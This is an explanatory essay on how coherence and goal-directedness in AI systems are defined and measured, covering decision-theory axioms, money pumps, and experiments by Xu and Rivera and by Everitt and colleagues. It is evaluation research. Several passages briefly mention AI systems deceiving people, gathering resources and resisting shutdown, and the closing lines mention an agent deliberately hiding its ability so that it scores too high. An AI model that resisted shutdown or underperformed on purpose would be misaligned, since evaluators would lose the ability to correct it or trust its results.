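# Measuring the coherence of AI behaviour across tasks, and how it differs from goal-directedness

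## What coherence and goal-directedness mean

Coherence is the degree to which a system's choices or behaviour fit together across questions, runs and contexts. Goal-directedness is a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. A system can have either property without the other, and a test for one can miss the other entirely. Writers on AI risk have often treated the two as one property, since the machine they had in mind had both. *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, a report on small systems that learn by trial and reward, even uses "coherence/goal-directedness" as a single term. Most recent work on both properties concerns large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting programs behind today's chatbots, and the agents that developers make by giving an LLM a task and some tools.

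Suppose a water company gives an AI agent two jobs. The first is to write a maintenance plan for a pumping station, where a worn valve has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a chlorine leak. The agent recommends spending £200,000 to remove that risk. The second job is to cut the budget of a second station with the same kind of worn valve, the same chance of a leak and the same number of people living nearby. The agent rejects a £20,000 valve repair as poor value. In both jobs, it reads every inspection report, checks its sums and redoes the plan when a figure looks wrong.

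An evaluator who scores effort on each job separately will give this agent full marks on both. The inconsistency appears only when comparing the two jobs. The agent treats avoiding the same leak as worth at least £200 million in the first job (£200,000 divided by 0.001) but less than £20 million in the second.

### The vocabulary of choice

A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which a system picks an action in each situation. It is usually written π(a | x), the probability of action a given input x. For example, a dispatcher's policy might be to send the nearest van nine times in ten and some other van the tenth time. *Context* means the wider task within which a system makes a choice. Writing a news article and writing a school essay are different contexts, even if both require choosing which fact to put first. An *outcome* is a described state of the world that a system compares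 with another, such as "You receive a pet parrot", an example from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025).

A *preference* for outcome x over outcome y, written x ≻ y, means that the system ranks x above y, as when it takes the parrot over £50. It doesn't imply that the system has inner desires. How the evaluator learned the ranking does matter. A *stated preference* is what a system says it would choose when the answer has no consequences, such as when an agent ticks "parrot" on a questionnaire. A *revealed preference* is what a system's choices show when it must act on them or bear their consequences, such as when an agent spends its budget on the parrot.

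A set of preferences forms a ranking if it meets two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives as its first two axioms. One of them, *completeness*, holds if, for any two outcomes, the system ranks one above the other or counts them as equal. A system that ranks apples against pears but has no verdict on a career in law against a career in music fails this condition. Having no verdict is different from a tie, because adding a penny to one of two tied options makes the system prefer that option, but a system with no verdict may still have none after the penny is added.

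*Transitivity* holds if a system that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The standard failure is a preference cycle, which AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates with fruit. Someone prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. If they have an apple, they will pay a little to swap it for a quince, a little more to swap the quince for a pear, and a little more to swap the pear for an apple. They end up with their original apple and less money.

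Philosophers disagree about whether completeness should be one of the conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many hold that rationality governs the judgements an agent has but doesn't require it to have one on every question. Most decision theorists require only that the agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without violating the other conditions, especially transitivity. An evaluator should therefore hesitate to mark "I can't rank these" as an error.

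A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome so that U(x) > U(y) exactly when the system prefers x to y, written x ≻ y. If a system prefers apple to pear and pear to quince, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 0, or 900, 5 and −2, because only their order matters.

The spacing between the numbers matters once the choices involve chance. Suppose a coin toss yields an apple on heads and a quince on tails. If the system values a gamble at the average utility of its prizes, the toss is worth 1.5 on the first set of numbers, less than a sure pear at 2. On the second set it is worth 449, far more than the pear at 5. Economists call this way of valuing gambles *expected utility*, and it rests in part on a further axiom, *independence*. If a system prefers A to B, it should also prefer getting A with probability p to getting B with probability p, when it gets C otherwise in both gambles. For example,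 a system that prefers apples to pears should prefer a one-in-ten chance of an apple to a one-in-ten chance of a pear, when it gets a quince otherwise in both gambles.

### Four things that go by the name of coherence

Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent when they are complete and transitive. This is the narrowest sense of coherence and has the most mathematics behind it. Evaluators test it by giving a system many choices and looking for cyclic preferences, or for choices between gambles that violate the independence axiom.

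A system can pass that test and still behave like the water company's agent, because the axioms allow it to count the day of the week, or the task at hand, as part of the outcome. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on every other day. She grants that this is not formally incoherent. An AI with such preferences may still serve its owner badly. If the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two together could have done better. Checking whether preferences hold across contexts therefore needs a separate test that changes the task around a choice but keeps the stakes the same.

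"Coherent" can also mean that results repeat. LLMs usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Suppose two systems estimate a quantity whose true value is 10. One answers 12 every time, and the other answers 8 on half its runs and 12 on the rest. Both are off by 2 on every run. The first system's error is constant, so someone could correct it by subtracting 2, while the second system's answers average 10, which leaves no constant error to correct. *Error-incoherence* is the share of a system's error on a task that comes from variation between runs rather than a repeated mistake. Measured on squared error, it is zero for the first system and 100% for the second. A system whose results repeat can still violate the axioms, for example by going round the same fruit cycle on every run.

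Another kind of coherence is the match between what a system says and what it does. An agent may consistently say, however the question is worded, that it would rather miss a deadline than skip a safety check, and then skip the check when the deadline comes. Its stated preferences are consistent with each other but not with its behaviour.

*Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* uses the term in another way, defining a policy's coherence by how likely it is that the policy came from drawing a reward at random and then optimising for it. This definition is closer to goal-directedness than to the senses of coherence above, since a high score means that the behaviour looks like the pursuit of a goal. Readers therefore learn very little from a statement that a model "is coherent" unless they also know which kind of coherence is meant and how it was tested.

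### Pursuing a goal and reaching it

The definition of goal-directedness at the head of this section comes from Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, who designed it to separate effort from success. In one of their tasks, an agent must build the tallest possible two-block tower, and it can measure any block as often as it likes, though each reading contains some random error. An agent that is bad at combining readings might measure every block twenty times, choose the wrong pair and still be fully goal-directed, because it did all it could. Another agent might be excellent at estimating heights when that is the whole task, but take only one careless reading per block here and choose the right pair by luck, succeeding without much goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues therefore score an agent against what it could have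 achieved by fully using its own abilities, rather than against a perfect result.

Ability confounds any measure based only on results. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an agent that fails every time may lack the skill rather than the goal.

Under a rival definition from MacDermott and colleagues, a decision is goal-directed to the extent that one can predict it well by supposing that it optimises some utility function. For example, if a mouse in a maze keeps turning towards the cheese, the hypothesis that it wants cheese predicts its turns. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reply with a maze that contains no cheese. Every route is then equally good, and a mouse hunting eagerly for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. They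 also question which goal the mouse has, since much the same path would fit wanting this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that attributing it to a system only describes how well a formal model fits that system.

Their second objection is weaker when the evaluator writes the goal into the prompt, as Everitt and colleagues do, because nobody then has to guess the goal. But it still applies, since developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or to finish promptly, and Everitt and colleagues accept that such training could conflict directly with measuring blocks very carefully. A low score then means that the system did not apply its abilities to the goal as written, and it may have been pursuing a different one.

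### Four simple systems

Each of the systems below is deliberately crude, so that its two scores are easy to read off.

| System | Coherence | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical chooser: takes whichever outcome comes first in the dictionary | High, in every context and on every run | None |
| Diligent contractor: works hard on each job, with priorities that clash between jobs | Low across contexts | High on each job |
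| Route planner: ranks routes by travel time in every city and searches hard for the fastest | High | High |
| Coin-flipper: settles every choice and every action by chance | Low between runs | None |

The alphabetical chooser satisfies the axioms better than most people would. Its preferences are complete because any two different descriptions have a dictionary order, and transitive because that order never loops. Utilities of 3 for apple, 2 for pear and 1 for quince describe its choices exactly. But if "apple" is relabelled "ripe apple", the fruit falls from first place to last. If the chooser had money and access to a shop, it would do nothing to get apples. It sorts descriptions but doesn't pursue anything it could apply its abilities to. Some utility function fits any behaviour, so if that were enough to say the chooser pursues alphabetical order, every system would count as pursuing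 something, and the notion of pursuit could not distinguish one system from another.

The idea is closely related to an argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Grace sums up his view of goal-directedness partly by contrast with an agent that is content to always take the option labelled "A". If the labels on parrot and £50 are swapped, this agent changes its choice, whereas the alphabetical chooser does not. The label-following agent therefore has no stable preference between those outcomes.

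Like the water company's agent, the diligent contractor may have coherent preferences within each job but conflicting ones between jobs. Grace compares this sort of conflict to a firm that cycles through three chief executives with different views of everything, so that it tries to expand into textiles one week and cuts everything outside the core business the next. Much of the firm's effort cancels out. As Grace describes Shah's usage, goal-directedness partly means behaving similarly across situations, which would make the contractor less goal-directed by definition. The definition from Everitt and colleagues avoids this by measuring goal-directedness relative to one given goal at a time.

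Whether an agent that chooses by flipping a coin counts as coherent depends on the kind of coherence being measured. If it chooses once between each pair of three outcomes, there are eight equally likely patterns of choice. Two of them are cycles, so the agent contradicts itself a quarter of the time. If the exercise is repeated a thousand times and the answers are pooled, every pair comes out close to 50–50. This looks like indifference between all three outcomes, which is both complete and transitive. Comparing the runs with one another would immediately show the randomness that pooling hides.

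Coherence and goal-directedness may still tend to grow together. Grace argues that they do, because an entity that works for something on one occasion and against it on the next wastes effort, and removing the conflict will usually make it pursue roughly the same goals more forcefully. AI Impacts adds that an entity can reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough from it to care, treats the loss as a reason to become consistent, and can change its own preferences. The pressure to become coherent may be so weak that it often makes no difference. It also doesn't affect an entity without preferences, such as one that chooses by flipping a coin.

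### Why safety evaluators want both

Everitt and colleagues describe excessive goal-directedness as a prerequisite for an AI to pursue a longer-term goal by unsafe or unethical means, such as deceiving people or gathering resources it was not supposed to have. Developers still want a good deal of goal-directedness, because an agent that makes little effort is not much use. Under most ethical rules, an agent should pursue its goals within limits, such as making money without committing fraud.

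Measuring coherence is useful mainly because it helps evaluators predict what an AI system will do. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the risk from a system depends on what it is inclined to do as well as what it can do. If its preferences are coherent, an evaluator who knows some of them can infer others, including harmful ones. If they are not, good behaviour in one context is weak evidence of good behaviour in another. For example, a team that had tested the water company's agent only on the maintenance plan would have judged it cautious and given it control of the budget.

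In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera treat behaviour that is both coherent and goal-directed as a key prerequisite for an AI system to pursue unintended goals. A coherent, goal-directed planner with a bad goal in place of travel time would pursue that goal in every task it was given.

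## Deciding which behaviour would count as incoherent

Before calling any behaviour incoherent, an evaluator has to decide which outcomes to treat as different and which goals to accept as explanations. Grace gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. If outcomes are places, the traveller has paid for two flights and ended up where they started, but if outcomes are whole trips, they have bought a holiday. We know that people want holidays, so we don't call the traveller inconsistent. Evaluators lack this common knowledge about what an AI agent might want, so they have to list the possible goals themselves.

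### A money pump in three trades

The usual argument against preference cycles is the *money pump*, a series of trades that each look good to the agent but together leave it worse off. Suppose a trader has the fruit cycle described earlier, starts with an apple and £100, and will pay £1 to swap any fruit for one it prefers.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple and £1 | Quince | £99 |
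| 2 | Quince and £1 | Pear | £98 |
| 3 | Pear and £1 | Apple | £97 |

The trader has its apple back and is £3 poorer. After 33 rounds it has £1 left. Decision theorists call its strategy *dominated*, meaning that another strategy does better in some respect the agent cares about and no worse in any other. Here the better strategy is to refuse every trade.

This pump works only on a trader that considers one trade at a time. Suppose the trader knows all three offers in advance, and a refusal ends the series. It can work out that once it has the pear, it will pay for the apple. Accepting the second trade therefore means finishing with an apple and £97, and it would rather have a quince and £99. So it stops after the first trade, having paid £1 for a fruit it prefers. Its preferences are still cyclic, so escaping a pump doesn't show that a system's preferences are free of cycles. For this reason,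 *Money-Pump Arguments*, a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, requires such an argument to show that the agent would pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it faced.

Writers on AI safety have built a larger argument from this idea, which Thornley (2023) reconstructs in *There are no coherence theorems*. First, certain theorems supposedly show that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Second, sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose dominated strategies, so they can be represented as maximising expected utility. Writers often add that such systems will probably pursue goals, gather resources and resist being switched off. If all this were true, theory would guarantee that the most capable systems are both coherent and goal-directed, and there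 would be little need to measure either property in them.

In the best-known of these theorems, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and *continuity*. Suppose, for example, that an agent prefers an apple to a pear and a pear to a quince. Continuity requires that it prefer some gamble between the apple and the quince to getting the pear for certain, and that it prefer getting the pear for certain to some other gamble between the two.

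### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah's objection concerns the move from maximising utility to pursuing goals. He points out that a utility function exists for any behaviour whatsoever, and it is easy to construct. Let h be a history, meaning everything that has happened so far, including the agent's own actions. Let π(h) be the action that the agent's policy picks after that history. Then define

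U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise,

and add up the scores over time. An agent that makes T decisions according to its policy scores T, and no other behaviour can score more over the same number of decisions. (If an agent could prolong its run by departing from the policy, it might collect extra points later. The function should then pay nothing after the first departure.)

The fruit trader scores 1 for each trade it accepts, 3 in total. If it had refused the second trade, it could have scored at most 2. The trader therefore gets the highest possible score by this measure, even though it lost £3 for nothing. An agent that flips a coin at every decision also gets the highest possible score under an even simpler function, which gives every history the same number.

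According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Shah argues that maximising a utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. The comment accepts this as technically sound, but says it misses an important connection between utility maximisation and goal-directedness. A utility function constructed to fit an agent's behaviour is little use for predicting what the agent will do next, because nobody can write it down without already knowing the policy.

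Judging only the final situation, here the fruit and money the trader ends up with, doesn't avoid the problem. Finishing with an apple and £97 maximises any utility function that ranks that outcome highest, as the trader's would if it badly wanted to get rid of £3. The £3 is a loss only if the evaluator also assumes that the trader prefers more money to less.

### Pressure from the inside

Grace accepts that every behaviour fits some utility function, but she thinks Shah's conclusion is often taken too far. She argues that predicting advanced AI depends on how probable each kind of behaviour is, and that coherence can change those probabilities without ruling anything out. She also argues that behaviour can look coherent even when the preferences producing it conflict.

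Her example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally saves $1 a week by agreeing that the owner will use the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for morning classes they can't attend, when $5 would have bought a membership without the evening restriction. Perhaps the assistant likes agreeing to things, in which case it did well. But if it wants its owner to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weights these wants differently in each comparison, it is giving away money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

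Grace describes three ways this pressure could act. The agent may reform itself, its makers may correct it or select for success, or more coherent agents may outcompete it. She expects reform to make small changes. For example, a creature that wavers between valuing a red ball at ten blue balls and at fifteen will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to start wanting one exact sequence of red and blue balls, or something unrelated, such as riding a dolphin. This supports her view that coherence and goal-directedness tend to grow together.

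She is careful about how much this proves, since humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years. She gives a reason to expect some movement in one direction but doesn't estimate its size, so her argument can't replace measurement.

It also makes measurement harder, because it depends on what happens inside the system. The three gym transactions alone aren't enough to tell a muddled assistant from one that enjoys saying yes, but more offers could be. An assistant that just likes agreeing would also accept a price rise to $20 for the same membership, whereas one that cares about its owner's money should refuse.

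### Agents that cannot rank everything

Thornley disputes the first step of the coherence argument. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not concern dominated strategies or exploitation. It also requires completeness, so an agent that neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them cannot be represented as maximising expected utility. The question is whether such an agent would have to pursue dominated strategies or be open to exploitation.

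*There are no coherence theorems* illustrates a gap with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. The agent prefers neither, and still has no preference when a dollar is added to the egg. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents of this kind. Suppose the agent has the egg and the dollar. It might swap them for the album, since it has no preference between the two options. It might then swap the album for the egg alone, for the same reason, and end up without the dollar.

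Unlike the fruit trader, whose preferences require each trade, at least if it doesn't look ahead, this agent isn't required by its preferences to make either swap. It can protect itself with a policy of never choosing anything it likes strictly less than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it will not accept the egg alone, so it keeps the album. Thornley proves that following this policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. He adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so they don't apply to this agent either.

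A defender could try to build a coherence theorem by combining the Complete Class Theorem with money-pump arguments. The Complete Class Theorem does concern dominated strategies. Under it, a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a nonzero probability. But the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so the money pumps would have to establish both. They don't establish completeness, because Thornley's policy lets an agent keep its preference gaps and lose nothing. Ruling out cycles doesn't guarantee transitivity either. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but does not rank A against C, violates transitivity without having a cycle to exploit.

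Doody's *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* raises another problem for Thornley's proof, which assumes that strict preferences are transitive. Doody argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it obeys the principle that an agent shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative. He also argues that violating transitivity exposes an agent to money pumps. If Doody is right, an agent with incomplete preferences must give up either the principle or the guarantee that Thornley's proof provides.

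A sceptic could also doubt that a capable and useful system would have gaps. That is a prediction about what developers will build, which no theorem can settle. Thornley seems to have the stronger argument on the narrower question of what the cited theorems prove.

His policy requires the agent to remember what it turned down, so an LLM agent whose developers clear its memory between the two offers can't follow it and may lose the dollar. An agent that does remember will behave on that run as if it ranked the album at least as high as the egg with the dollar, and both above the egg alone. To find the gap, an evaluator must make fresh offers, adding a dollar first to one side and then to the other, and see whether the extra dollar ever decides the choice.

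In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) draw on this debate to argue that maximising expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. It isn't necessary because an agent can reason well without putting everything on one scale. It isn't sufficient because the theory doesn't specify which preferences an agent ought to have, and consistent preferences can be terrible. Developers could instead build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only locally. A translation program, for example, might rank the possible translations of a sentence without ranking a good translation against a repaired car.

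Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also consider expected utility theory only weakly informative about what AI systems will do, and suggest studying the systems' mechanisms or the economic and evolutionary pressures on them. Shah's construction supports their view when the claim is only that a system maximises some utility function, but an evaluator can still learn a good deal from a more specific claim. If the water company's agent valued preventing a chlorine leak at £200 million in every task, it would have approved the £20,000 repair. It rejected the repair, so it does not value prevention that highly in every task.

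### What an evaluator can still test

An evaluator can still measure incoherence after settling what the axioms leave open. For the fruit trader, the evaluator has to decide that outcomes consist of fruit and money, that more money is better, and that the trader knew what it was being offered. Under those assumptions, paying £3 to get the same apple back is a mistake. For the water company's agent, the important decision is to count a leak as the same outcome in both jobs. The evaluator should also count gaps separately from cycles.

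Considering fewer possible goals also makes the question testable. Budget-based tests of rationality consider only utility functions in which more of every good is better, then check whether any of them fits a set of purchases.

A short list of candidate goals can leave out goals that a system has. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that rewards tied to the current state can't express preferences that extend over time. If a robot has to visit every room once, in order, and return to its dock, an evaluator who tries to explain its behaviour by assigning a reward to each room may conclude that it is wandering about. Favouring simpler explanations doesn't fully solve the problem either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a preference for simple models can't exclude some very implausible explanations, including the hypothesis that people act to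 get as little of what they want as possible.

### Comparing a policy with random goals and random behaviour

Xu and Rivera replace the list of goals with a probability distribution over them. They work with *Markov decision processes*, simple model worlds in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A *reward function* gives each move a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. As *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* notes, every policy is optimal for some reward function of this kind. Xu and Rivera therefore ask how many reward functions a policy is good for, compared with other policies.

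They imagine obtaining a policy in two ways. *Uniform policy sampling* picks an action at random for every state. *Uniform reward sampling* draws a random reward for every move, from −1 to 1, and then picks a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for those rewards. The score of a policy π₀ is the ratio of its probabilities under the two methods:

G(π₀) = P(π₀ | random reward) / P(π₀ | random policy)

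Suppose a policy has probability 0.02 under reward sampling and 0.005 under policy sampling. Its score is 0.02 / 0.005 = 4. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose the sampling method and gets this policy. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from reward sampling is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.005) = 0.8. Each number determines the other, since 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4. A score of 1 means the policy is equally likely under both methods, and a score near 0 means hardly any sampled reward would lead to the policy.

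A world with two rooms, a hall and a kitchen, shows what determines the score. In each room an agent can stay or move to the other, so there are four possible policies, each with probability 0.25 under policy sampling. Each of the four actions gets a random reward, and the agent values distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones. The optimal policies are then as follows.

| Policy | Random policy | Random reward | Score |
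|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the hall and stay there | 0.25 | 0.354 | 1.42 |
| Go to the kitchen and stay there | 0.25 | 0.354 | 1.42 |
| Keep moving between the rooms | 0.25 | 0.292 | 1.17 |
| Stay in whichever room it starts in | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The last policy scores zero because one room almost always gives at least slightly more reward than the other, and a patient agent would go there. But a guard ordered to stay at its post would follow exactly this policy, and it would be pursuing a simple goal perfectly. The policy is optimal only if both rooms are equally good places to stay, and random rewards are almost never exactly equal. The score therefore depends heavily on which distribution of rewards the evaluator chooses.

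In larger worlds, nobody can calculate these probabilities by listing the possibilities. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 4¹⁰ policies, just over a million, and a tiny change in the rewards can alter which one is best. Xu and Rivera instead generate many policies by both methods and train a classifier, a program that learns to tell which method produced each policy. They convert its estimated probability into a score the same way 0.8 became 4.

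Uniform reward sampling also treats all goals as equally plausible, including convoluted ones that attach a different value to every move. Real goals, such as reaching one particular place, are often easier to describe. Xu and Rivera represent this with *sparse* rewards, which they give only to a limited number of randomly chosen moves. An agent may then have to take many steps before it receives any reward, which should favour policies that look far ahead.

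Sparse sampling gives a second comparison, between sparse and ordinary random rewards. Suppose the policy with probability 0.02 under ordinary random rewards and 0.005 under random behaviour has probability 0.06 under sparse sampling. It then scores 0.06 / 0.02 = 3 on the new comparison. Comparing sparse sampling with random behaviour gives 0.06 / 0.005 = 12, which is this 3 multiplied by the 0.02 / 0.005 = 4 from the first comparison.

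### What the experiments of 2024 found

Xu and Rivera first tested the idea on 10,000 randomly generated worlds, each with 10 states and 4 actions. Actions were deterministic, and every state had a *self-loop*, an action that leaves the agent where it is. They computed an optimal policy for half the worlds and chose random actions for the other half. The classifiers had to distinguish the optimal policies from the random ones without seeing the rewards.

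Self-loops were the best predictor, followed by the number of other states within one step of those the policy visits, and then by how long the policy takes to start repeating itself. Policies with high scores tended to take fewer self-loops and keep more moves open. Combining these features improved accuracy by only about 0.01 to 0.04, and a small neural network did hardly better than logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. Xu and Rivera take the results as a sign that their measure tracks something related to power-seeking, because earlier theoretical work by Alexander Turner and colleagues had linked the same features to it. The two-room world also suggests a simpler explanation, which is that random rewards usually give an agent some reason to move.

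The classifiers also could not reliably separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for ordinary random rewards. They had little to detect in less structured worlds, where each action led to a random mixture of states. When Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 reward functions in these worlds, the most common optimal policy appeared only one to three times, so the optimal policies were spread almost as evenly as random policies.

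Xu and Rivera found a more worrying problem in Taxi, a game with 500 states in which a cab has to collect a passenger and deliver them to the right place. They changed 70 to 80 actions in each trained policy so that the cab got stuck in loops, but the classifiers rated these sabotaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. In another test, they changed which actions the cab took but kept it still wherever it had been still before, and again the ratings barely changed. They suspected that the classifiers were mostly detecting how often the policy stays put, and counted the result as evidence against their method. They rightly placed these tests in an appendix and called them inconclusive, partly because there is no agreement on which policies are goal-directed.

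They then tried something similar with LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta with about seven billion parameters. They trained some copies on school mathematics problems in the usual way, correcting every *token* (a word or piece of a word) of the target answer. For other copies, they corrected only one random token, as a rough stand-in for sparse rewards. A classifier learned to distinguish the two groups by their internal activity. When Xu and Rivera applied it to copies trained on a different set of mathematics problems, it ranked the one-token models as the sparsest, then those trained on ten tokens, then those trained on every token. Accuracy was above 70% for the models trained on every token.

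This shows that the density of training feedback leaves a trace inside a model, and that the trace carries over from one set of mathematics problems to another. It is only weak evidence about goals, because a model that received feedback on one token per answer is not necessarily more goal-directed than one that received feedback on every token. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifier may have learned quirks of their training process, and they did not show that it works on other kinds of model.

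In their March 2024 forum post, *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, Xu and Rivera called the ratio "coherence". By October, they were using almost the same mathematics and the same main experiment under the name "goal-directedness". A reader who saw only the two titles could think they referred to measurements of different properties. The ratio measures how much a policy looks like the result of optimising a reward, compared with acting at random, in one particular world and with one particular distribution of rewards.

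The evaluator therefore can't use the ratio to check whether the water company's agent values a leak consistently across its two jobs, unless they put both jobs in the same model world. The ratio also doesn't measure how hard a system works towards an assigned goal, because it averages over goals that nobody assigned. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, MacDermott and colleagues' prediction-based measure, can instead be calculated for a specific utility function.

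## Measuring goal-directedness on a given task

Once the evaluator has named the goal, the main difficulty is separating effort from ability. To do this, Everitt and colleagues test the agent's skills one at a time and then check how fully it uses them on a larger task.

### Scoring an agent against its own best

In the two-block tower task with five blocks to choose from, each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall, with every height equally likely. A reading is typically off by about 10% of the block's height.

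The evaluator first gives the agent the smaller task of estimating the height of a single block, with no limit on the number of readings. The errors in its final estimates show how accurately it can measure when it has nothing else to do.

A program then simulates an agent that measures just as accurately while building a tower. It takes a set of blocks from the real task, adds one of the recorded errors to each block's true height, and stacks the two blocks that now look tallest. The average true height of these towers over 10,000 repetitions estimates what the agent would achieve by fully using its skill. The program also stacks two blocks at random in each repetition, which gives the result for an agent that uses no skill.

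Finally, the evaluator works out where the agent's actual towers fall between these two averages:

GD(π, c, R) = (E[R_π] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_full] − E[R_random])

R is the quantity the agent is supposed to maximise, here the height of the tower, and E means the average over many runs. R_π is what the agent achieves with its policy π, and R_full is what an agent with ability c would achieve with the best policy. An agent that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A negative score means the agent did worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the evaluator underestimated its abilities.

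Suppose random towers average 15.0 cm. One agent measures well enough to average 17.3 cm with full effort but averages only 16.6 cm. It gains 1.6 cm of a possible 2.3 cm, so it scores 1.6 / 2.3 = 0.70. A second agent measures badly and could average only 16.6 cm with full effort. It reaches that average, so it scores 1.6 / 1.6 = 1.

| Agent | Random play | Full use of own skill | Actual result | Score |
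|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled but careless | 15.0 cm | 17.3 cm | 16.6 cm | 0.70 |
| Unskilled but diligent | 15.0 cm | 16.6 cm | 16.6 cm | 1.00 |

An agent that knew every height exactly would average 17.5 cm. Both agents would score 1.6 / 2.5 = 0.64 against that standard, and the evaluator couldn't tell which had been careless.

An agent can still score well when it is quite careless. An agent that takes one reading of each block and stacks the two that look tallest would average about 17.2 cm, because the blocks differ in height by more than the usual error. If it could average 17.3 cm using its full skill, it would score about 0.96 with very little work. An agent that scores 0.70 has probably done something worse, such as leaving one or two blocks unmeasured. Counting the readings is therefore a useful check on the score.

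### What eight models did with blocks

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks. They used three, four and five blocks, and 30 random seeds for each task and subtask. (A seed fixes the random details of a run, such as the heights of the blocks.)

They called the tower task Information Gathering. In the second task, Cognitive Effort, the prompt lists the block heights, and the agent has to divide all the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible. The agent has to think rather than measure, because the heights are given and five blocks can be divided in 15 ways. The subtasks test whether it can list the possible divisions, work out the tower heights and pick the best division.

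In Plan and Execute, the agent must also build the two towers, one move at a time. Each move has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and the environment's reply has a 20% chance of including a Wikipedia passage as a distraction. In the Combined task, the agent must also measure the heights, because it does not know them at the start.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They also appeared to fall somewhat short on the two tasks that involved measuring, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure. All eight models took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

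In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. Three of the measurements were within 0.7 cm of one another, which is less than the typical measurement error for blocks of that size. The model wrote that it should probably measure again, but it did not, and it built a poor pair of towers.

On Plan and Execute, no model performed perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high for goal-directedness because they carried out their plans about as well as they had when building was the only task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when tested on building alone but did no better than the other models on the full task, so they got lower goal-directedness scores. This difference would not be visible from the finished towers alone.

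Models can also perform worse in long conversations, which might explain the lost accuracy without any lack of effort. To test this, Everitt and colleagues had the Gemini models do the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so conversation length does not fully explain the loss. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some conditions.

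The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Two other tests gave similar rankings, with some exceptions. In one, a tower of 15 blocks fell partway through, and the agent could rebuild it or give up. The Gemini models did not fit the usual order in this test. In the other, Everitt and colleagues counted how many measurements a model took when measuring was its only job, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not fit the order. The weaker models also sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement, which an evaluator could easily mistake for persistence.

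Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to try harder on the tower task helped only a little. Everitt and colleagues told it to "really go for it" in some runs and that its answer didn't matter in others. Encouragement improved its results and discouragement made them worse, most clearly with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below what its measuring skill would have allowed. The effect could be larger for other models or tasks.

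### What the score takes for granted

The method assumes that an agent tries harder on a small subtask than on a large task. If an agent is equally careless on both, the evaluator will mistake its carelessness for a lack of skill. If the careless agent in the table had also rushed its single-block estimates, so that the simulation put its full skill at 16.6 cm instead of 17.3 cm, it would have scored 1.00. An agent that deliberately hid its ability in the subtasks would also score too high.

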